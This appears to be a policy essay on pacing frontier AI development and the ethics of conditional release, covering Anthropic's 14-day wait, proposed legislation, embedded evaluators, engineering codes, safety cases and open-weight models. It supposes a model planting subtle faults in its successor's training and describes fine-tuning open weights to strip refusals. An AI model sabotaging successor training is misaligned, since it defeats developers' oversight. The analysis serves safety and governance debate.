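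A model used internally can also affect its successors. Claude writes more than 80% of the code that Anthropic adds to its systems. METR, after working inside the company from August to October, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (range 1.3 to 3 times). METR attributed around 80% of the speed-up to the company's own use of AI. If a model introduces subtle faults into the next one's training, withdrawing the first model won't remove them.

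OpenAI's framework already requires safeguards during development for its most dangerous class of model. Anthropic's 14-day wait is narrower. Staff can't use a new model that advances the frontier for research aimed at making future models more capable until the 14 days end, but they can use it for safety and security work once the company has cleared it for internal use. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and a first step towards preventing full **recursive self-improvement**, in which models build their own successors without human involvement.

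If a new model would make research s times as fast, and staff keep using the old model during a wait of w days, the wait delays research by w × (1 − 1/s) days.

| Speed-up from the new model | Lost to a 14-day wait | Lost to a 60-day wait | Lost to a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.3 days | 5.5 days | 8 days |
| 25% | 2.8 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 100% | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |

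The wait therefore slows research only slightly while new models add little to it, and slows it more as they add more, as a speed limit on self-improvement should. This calculation covers one model, but in practice the delays would accumulate over several. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) uses a much more elaborate forecasting model and estimates that a 14-day wait, applied to every new model, would put off the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. The six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime.

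These forecasts are very uncertain, and Lifland thinks the last figure is slightly too low. They also measure only lost time. Anthropic delayed pretraining mainly to secure the weights and improve alignment, so the delay could be worthwhile even if it barely slows the company down.

### The law Amodei proposes

Amodei argues that voluntary measures aren't enough, because one careless company could endanger the public even if all the others behaved well. In Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he sets out principles for a law that would apply to companies at or near the frontier:

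- Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's risks when they begin training it and when they begin using it internally, as well as before selling it. They would also have to disclose serious incidents publicly.
- Government agencies, or outside organizations that they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
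- A significantly more capable model could not help to improve future models for 60 to 90 days, and an agency could extend the wait.
- The government could stop companies from training or deploying models that pass set levels of ability without matching improvements in safety and security.

The government could block commercial release and internal use if the risk to the public was unacceptable. It would have to follow a defined administrative process, which the June order lacked. Lifland supports this power but doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgments while the science of risk assessment is so young. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also says the rules would protect established companies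 from new competitors.

Anthropic's lobbying has been less ambitious than the essay. According to Tech Trenches, the company had been promoting a draft bill in Congress, which became public in October. The draft would have let only the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. It would also have overridden some state rules. An Anthropic policy lead soon said the company would revise that part, and Amodei now wants states to be free to go further in most areas. He also wants companies to stay liable for harm caused by their carelessness, even when they comply with the law.

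### Can outsiders check?

In October, Anthropic told investors in its stock market listing documents that it had delayed pretraining a new model by more than a month. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date for pretraining or will see the work begin. That objection goes a little too far, given the earlier disclosure. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement in the documents would carry legal risk, so some delay probably happened. Investors still can't tell from the documents whether the safety work was any good.

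In his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls embedded evaluators the key to verifying any promise to slow down. METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have people inside Anthropic. However, Mowshowitz thinks the evaluators don't have an employee's full access, partly because companies want to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Tech Trenches adds that the essay doesn't say whether anyone checks compliance with the 14-day wait. A published log of which jobs used a new model, checked by one of the evaluators, would answer much of that criticism.

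The evaluators can report what they see, but Anthropic decides when its classifiers are good enough and when pretraining can begin. Amodei partly concedes the point, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". In the meantime, Anthropic could publish its standard for the classifiers before retesting them, so that others would notice if it lowered the standard.

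### Rivals, and the case for stopping

Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. If customers move to a competitor with weaker safeguards, holding back a model may do little for public safety. Amodei replies that careful companies can put pressure on the others. He says he asks people who join Anthropic because of a safety practice to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies often then take more interest in the practice. That may work for practices that are easy to copy. It is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of sales, which is why his argument relies so much on legislation.

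He calls six weeks a very substantial delay, since the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic had raised $81 billion when it listed on 19 November, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay.

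Lifland thinks companies should pause AI research and development as soon as possible while the US tries to negotiate a slowdown with China, because making advanced AI safe will probably take many years. If the talks fail and China races ahead, he would have companies resume as slowly as they can without losing to China. In the shorter term, he would limit the computing power that companies can use for AI research. Amodei is open to such limits but prefers to block models that lack adequate safeguards, because that rewards companies for making their models safer.

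Amodei considers a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz says Amodei doesn't explain why he is confident that he would notice in time.

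## The argument for conditional release and the objections to it

Most of the people who approved these releases relied on roughly the same argument, though they seldom set it out in full. It has four premises:

1. Some faults appear only when people use a system.
2. Delay harms people too.
3. The makers can limit the harm while they are still learning about the system.
4. Someone will act on what they learn.

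If all four premises hold, conditional release gives people a system's benefits sooner and leads to a better system than more testing would. But the premises have to hold for the specific fault that might cause harm. A drug side effect that strikes one patient in 10,000 fits the first premise, because researchers would need about 30,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing it, far more than most trials enroll. The 737 MAX's known fault did not fit it, because a simulator trial would probably have exposed the danger without putting passengers at risk.

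### Engineering as a social experiment

In their 1983 textbook *Ethics in Engineering*, Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger describe engineering as a form of social experimentation. Engineers can't fully predict how a new product will affect people, so releasing it is partly a way to find out. In *Society as a laboratory* (1994), Krohn and Weyer see a growing tendency to test research outside the laboratory, and argue that responsibility has to grow with it.

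If a release is an experiment, the people it affects are its subjects, and medical researchers normally need their subjects' informed consent. Martin and Schinzinger apply the same principle to engineering. They propose that when engineers can't identify everyone at risk, the information a rational person would need should be shared widely in a form people can understand, and a group representing people with similar interests and exposure to risk should consent on their behalf.

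Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher at Delft University of Technology, argues in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015) that group consent, Martin and Schinzinger's substitute for individual consent, is inadequate. The information the group needs may not exist yet, since the release is supposed to produce it. Martin and Schinzinger also leave unclear whether the group must agree unanimously. Requiring unanimity would let one member block a technology however much good it would do, while majority rule would bind a minority that hasn't really consented.

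In *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems* (2015), Kroes, another Delft philosopher, doubts that these releases are experiments in the scientific sense. He points out that an experimenter normally controls a system from outside and keeps it the same until the experiment ends. A new technology often depends on laws and human operators as well as hardware, and no experimenter is outside all of these. For example, the remote assistant who wrongly told a Waymo car that a school bus had no active signals was as much a part of the system as the software was.

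Conditional release treats the release as an experiment and assumes that someone can stop it. If nobody is outside the experiment, the power to stop it has to be created deliberately. Makers also keep revising the system. Each revision is strictly a new experiment, so they have to justify applying the old results to it.

### Van de Poel's conditions

Van de Poel replaces the single requirement of consent with 16 conditions. He started from four principles of medical ethics, looked at how three codes for research on human subjects apply them, and adapted the results to technology. The examples in the table come from the earlier cases.

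| Principle | Conditions | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Use other reasonable ways of learning first; monitor data and risks while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks; scale up deliberately; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; don't undermine resilience | Waymo added cities and types of road one at a time |
| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; divide responsibilities clearly | Google's policies name who enforces an error budget |
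| Respect autonomy | Inform the subjects; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; let subjects influence the experiment; let them withdraw | The Artemis II astronauts knew about the heat shield's flaw before they flew |
| Be just | Protect vulnerable people or make sure they particularly benefit; share hazards and benefits fairly; reverse harm or compensate for it | Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away from schools at the start and end of the day |

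The 737 MAX did badly against this list between its two crashes. Boeing and the FAA ran no such trial, and the directive didn't mention MCAS. Passengers could refuse to board, but few had any reason to consider refusing.

Van de Poel treats the conditions as duties that hold unless a stronger moral reason overrides them, and he expects people to revise them with experience. Some of the conditions will conflict. For example, starting with a small group limits the risk but concentrates the early hazards on that group.

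One of his departures from medical ethics seems too lenient. The medical codes require an experiment's expected benefits to justify its risks, whereas he requires only a reasonable expectation of some benefit, because nobody knows enough about an experimental technology to calculate a ratio. But a product could meet that condition by offering a small benefit while risking much greater harm. Even a rough comparison would be better than none, and the condition on containing risks only partly solves this problem.

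### What professional codes demand

The code of the US National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires individual engineers to approve only documents that conform to the applicable standards. If someone overrules their judgment in a way that endangers life or property, they must notify their employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

NSPE's ethics board applied the code to software in Case 96-4, *Software Design Testing*. An engineer's company makes software for facilities such as nuclear plants and water treatment works. The software has passed extensive tests under existing standards, but the engineer knows that new draft standards are about to appear and that the software may not meet them. More tests would be expensive and delay the software by at least six months, and utility rates would rise significantly in the meantime.

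The board concluded that the engineer must recommend more testing and explain why it is necessary. The costs and the threat to jobs also deserve weight, but they should be considered separately from that recommendation so that the company can make an informed decision. The board did not require the company to run the tests, and it left how much testing is enough to reasonable professional judgment.

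In another case, the NSPE board found it "not unreasonable" for a company to refuse further internal tests of a product that had performed inconsistently. No government or industry standard covered the product, and the engineer had only general concerns. This result is uncomfortable for new technology, which often appears before standards for it exist. However, the board saw no clear ethical bar to the engineer taking part in a public hearing on safety standards, subject to some conditions.

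The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computing professionals, deals more directly with new technology in its 2018 code. It says members should take extraordinary care to find and reduce the risks of machine learning systems. If they can't reliably predict a system's future risks, they should reassess those risks frequently as the system changes in use, or not deploy it. This comes close to requiring conditional release, but the code doesn't specify which findings should lead to a system's withdrawal.

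### People who never agreed to the risk

A critic can accept all four premises and still object that the people exposed to a new product didn't consent. The argument for release also needs the ethical premise that benefits to some people can justify imposing a risk on others.

The best reply is that delay also imposes risks on people without their consent. Pedestrians never agreed to share the street with drunk drivers, and if every pedestrian could veto driverless cars, one person could keep everyone else exposed to that danger. Van de Poel therefore prefers collective approval. He adds the duties to protect vulnerable people and share hazards fairly because a majority could otherwise sacrifice a minority.

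This reply works best when the people at risk also benefit. Suppose a system prevents ten deaths a year among its users and causes two among bystanders. It saves eight lives overall, but the bystanders are worse off and have a serious complaint. If it prevented deaths in both groups, the lack of individual consent would matter much less. Waymo's record is encouraging here because its cars injure far fewer pedestrians than human drivers do. Makena was a harder case because a pregnant woman could accept the drug's risks for herself, but her child couldn't.

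### The value of waiting when harm is irreversible

The argument for conditional release assumes that makers can limit the damage while they learn, which may not hold when harm is irreversible. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued that irreversibility gives waiting a value of its own. If a developer clears a forest today, nobody can choose to preserve it next year, when they may know more about what it was worth. Economists call the value of learning before an irreversible decision the **quasi-option value**.

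Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives a two-period example that also fits a product release. Release costs 1 unit, which the makers can't recover, and the product is equally likely to bring in 2 units or nothing. Releasing it now is therefore worth −1 + ½ × 2 = 0 on average. If the makers wait one period and learn which kind of product they have, they can release it only if it will bring in 2 units, which gives them a ½ chance of a net gain of 1 unit. Waiting is then worth ½β, where β is today's value of one unit received next period, so it beats immediate release.

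Waiting isn't always better. If a good product brings in 4 units instead of 2, immediate release is worth −1 + ½ × 4 = 1 and waiting is worth ½ × 3β = 1.5β, so waiting is better only if β is more than 2/3. When people lose more by getting the product later, β is lower and the case for delay is weaker.

Defenders of conditional release can reply that Traeger assumes the makers learn simply by waiting. OECD's *Quasi-option value* accepts that delay gains nothing if it can't resolve the uncertainty. When a fault appears only in use, the makers will know no more next period unless somebody uses the product. They could instead release it to a tenth of the users, then decide about the rest. The table extends Traeger's second example to this option, assuming that β is 0.9 and that the small release has a tenth of the costs and benefits.

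| Decision | Average value if tests can reveal the answer | Average value if only use can reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Release to everyone now | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Wait one period | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Release to a tenth now, then decide about the rest | 1.32 | 1.32 |

Waiting is slightly better than the small release if laboratory tests can reveal the answer, but the small release is clearly best if only actual use can reveal it.

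But this assumes that a tenth of the release does at most a tenth of the damage. If a bad product did the full 1 unit of damage however few people had it, the small release would be worth only about 0.87, less than either alternative. The objection is therefore strongest where a small release can't keep the harm small, as could happen if a contagious organism escaped or someone stole a dangerous AI model's weights.

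Delay can also do irreversible harm. The OECD gives the example of climate policy, where waiting may avoid spending governments can't recover but allow warming they can't reverse. For a dying patient, waiting for a drug trial is as irreversible as taking the drug.

### Technologies that become hard to change

David Collingridge described a dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know how it will affect society. By the time they know, so much may depend on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

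OpenAI had a mild version of this problem with GPT-4o. In April 2025 it reversed a faulty update within days. When it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 that August, so many users objected that it soon restored the older model for paying subscribers. Some users had become attached to GPT-4o, which made removing it a different problem from reversing an update.

Supporters of gradual release think it can ease the dilemma. If a company finds a problem while few people depend on its product, it can still change course cheaply. Van de Poel traces the idea to thinkers such as Karl Popper, who preferred limited social experiments to revolutionary change. Collingridge himself later recommended trial and error, small steps and flexible technology.

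However, some effects appear only at scale. A city can't learn from a few hundred robotaxis what will happen to its buses when half the passengers switch to driverless cars. By the time they do, it may have cut bus routes that it can't quickly restore. Gradual release needs to preserve alternatives as well as start small, which is why van de Poel includes a condition on lock-in.

Regulators can also make an approval expire unless it is renewed. The European Union's conditional marketing authorization for drugs lasts one year unless the authorities renew it, whereas the FDA has to take steps to remove a drug with accelerated approval. Renewal can become routine, especially when patients rely on a drug, but somebody still has to defend the drug each year.

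### Makers who would rather not know

A company that profits from a release has little reason to look for evidence that would end it. This objection also casts doubt on the premise that someone will act, and on whether they will learn anything to act on. For example, makers of drugs with accelerated approval have often been slow to complete their confirmatory trials.

Suppose a product earns $10 million a month and has 24 months of sales ahead of it. A proper study would cost $5 million and has a 30% chance of finding a problem that ends sales at once. Running the study would therefore cost the company $5 million plus 30% of $240 million, or $77 million on average. If the fine for skipping the study were $20 million, the company would still save money by skipping it. But if sales had to stop without the study, skipping it would cost $240 million, and the company would have a strong reason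 to run it.

Defenders of early release can also point out that delay doesn't remove the conflict of interest, since a company testing a product before release also wants it to pass. But inconclusive evidence can block a product before release, whereas a product already on the market often stays there when the evidence is inconclusive. Good conditions preserve some of the earlier pressure on the company, for instance by capping the number of users until it has produced the results.

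An outside reviewer can help only if they look hard enough for problems. A British military aircraft was lost even though an independent adviser had been involved in its safety case.

### Safety cases that assume safety

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) reports that BAE Systems and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the aircraft's safety case, with the defense company QinetiQ as independent adviser.

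The Nimrod safety case missed obvious risks, including the potential for a catastrophic fire. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* puts the consultancy fees for the second version of the safety case at more than £3 million. The Nimrod had flown for decades and most people assumed it was safe, so the safety case's authors documented the aircraft's safety instead of analyzing it. This resembles the normalization of deviance at NASA, where safe flights also reassured people more than they should have.

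The review is also relevant to the problem of incentives. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had not told its customer how many hazards it had left "Open" or "Unclassified", many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. The ministry's team and QinetiQ's representatives came away with a false sense of security.

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in a 2011 paper that the purpose of a safety case encourages such mistakes. People who set out to show that a system is safe tend to notice supporting evidence and explain away the rest, a habit called confirmation bias. Leveson thinks safety engineers should instead try to show that the system is unsafe.

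Engineers can learn more about whether a system is safe by searching for hazards than by looking for favorable evidence. Suppose a system is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and that engineers who look for favorable evidence can find it for 95% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones. Finding it raises the chance that the system is safe from 50% to only 54%. Now suppose a determined search for hazards finds nothing serious in 90% of safe systems but only 20% of unsafe ones. If that search finds nothing serious, the chance that the system is safe rises from 50% to 82%.

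Critics also question whether safety cases work. Sujan et al. (2016) cite studies, including Leveson's, that found little evidence that they are effective as a regulatory tool. Wilkinson, a risk consultant, replies in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper* that major accidents are so rare that it is hard to isolate the effect of safety cases. He finds most of Leveson's conclusions sensible but says that mature systems such as Britain's already follow most of them. Nimrod shows that this wasn't true of all British safety cases. Haddon-Cave (2017) later said that the military system had strayed from its purpose, with long and obscure documents, too little input from operators, and audits that checked only the process.

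His review recommended calling them "Risk Cases", so that authors would start from the risks instead of assuming safety, and having organizations write them in-house. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, it also asked for them to be succinct, proportionate and easy to understand, among other things. These changes should make the documents more useful, but a shorter document can still be just as biased.

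A method called Assurance 2.0 addresses the bias more directly. Authors have to search for **defeaters**, reasons why their argument could be wrong, and answer each one. In an argument that an AI model can't help with serious cyberattacks, a defeater might be that the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. *Assessing Confidence in Frontier AI Safety Cases* (2025) applies the method to such an argument. Barrett and colleagues found it difficult to put a number on their confidence, though the attempt could still improve the safety case. After release, the makers can also treat incidents as possible defeaters, and restrict the system if they can't answer one.

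### AI models that nobody can recall

Some developers publish their models' weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. Outside researchers can then study a model without the developer's permission, and a hospital can use it without sending patient data to another company. But the developer gives up most of the controls that conditional release depends on. It can't cut off an attacker, make anyone install a safer version or see how people use their copies. Users can also train the model further to remove its refusals.

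Recalling a dangerous model after people have downloaded it would achieve very little. If 100,000 people had downloaded it and 99% of them deleted it on request, 1,000 copies would remain, and their owners could make more. New faults will still appear in use, and delay may still harm people, but the developer can no longer count on limiting the damage or acting effectively on what it learns. The decision to publish therefore depends much more on evidence gathered beforehand, as with other irreversible releases.

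That evidence has to cover what the model could do after other people modify it. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible at dangerous biology and hacking tasks. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) reports that this version was weaker than OpenAI o3, an earlier model that the company hadn't classed as High in either area. The modified version may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open models. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

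This is a much better test than checking whether the original model refuses harmful requests. It still depends on OpenAI's researchers doing about as well as future attackers, who will have better tools and years to try. Comparing a model with those already available can also mislead if every developer does it. If each new model adds 5% to the most dangerous ability available, no single release looks important, but ten releases together add 63%.

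Developers can also try to leave dangerous knowledge out of a model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues filtered material related to biological threats out of the training data. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such material, and the filtering didn't noticeably harm their other abilities. The models could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so this protection is partial. It is useful because it stays with every copy of the model.

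A developer can keep more control by offering the model through its own service first and publishing the weights later, if at all. It can then correct faults and learn from real use before taking a step it can't reverse. OpenAI staged the release of GPT-2 differently in 2019, publishing larger and larger versions over about nine months. Neither approach fully shows what people will do with the final weights, because users of a hosted model can't retrain it freely and a smaller model may lack the abilities that make the largest one dangerous.

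For a model with few dangerous abilities, the benefits of publishing the weights may easily outweigh these uncertainties. The case for publishing is much weaker for models like GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5. Their developers judged them safe enough to release partly because they could monitor use and restrict access, and neither safeguard would apply to a downloaded copy.
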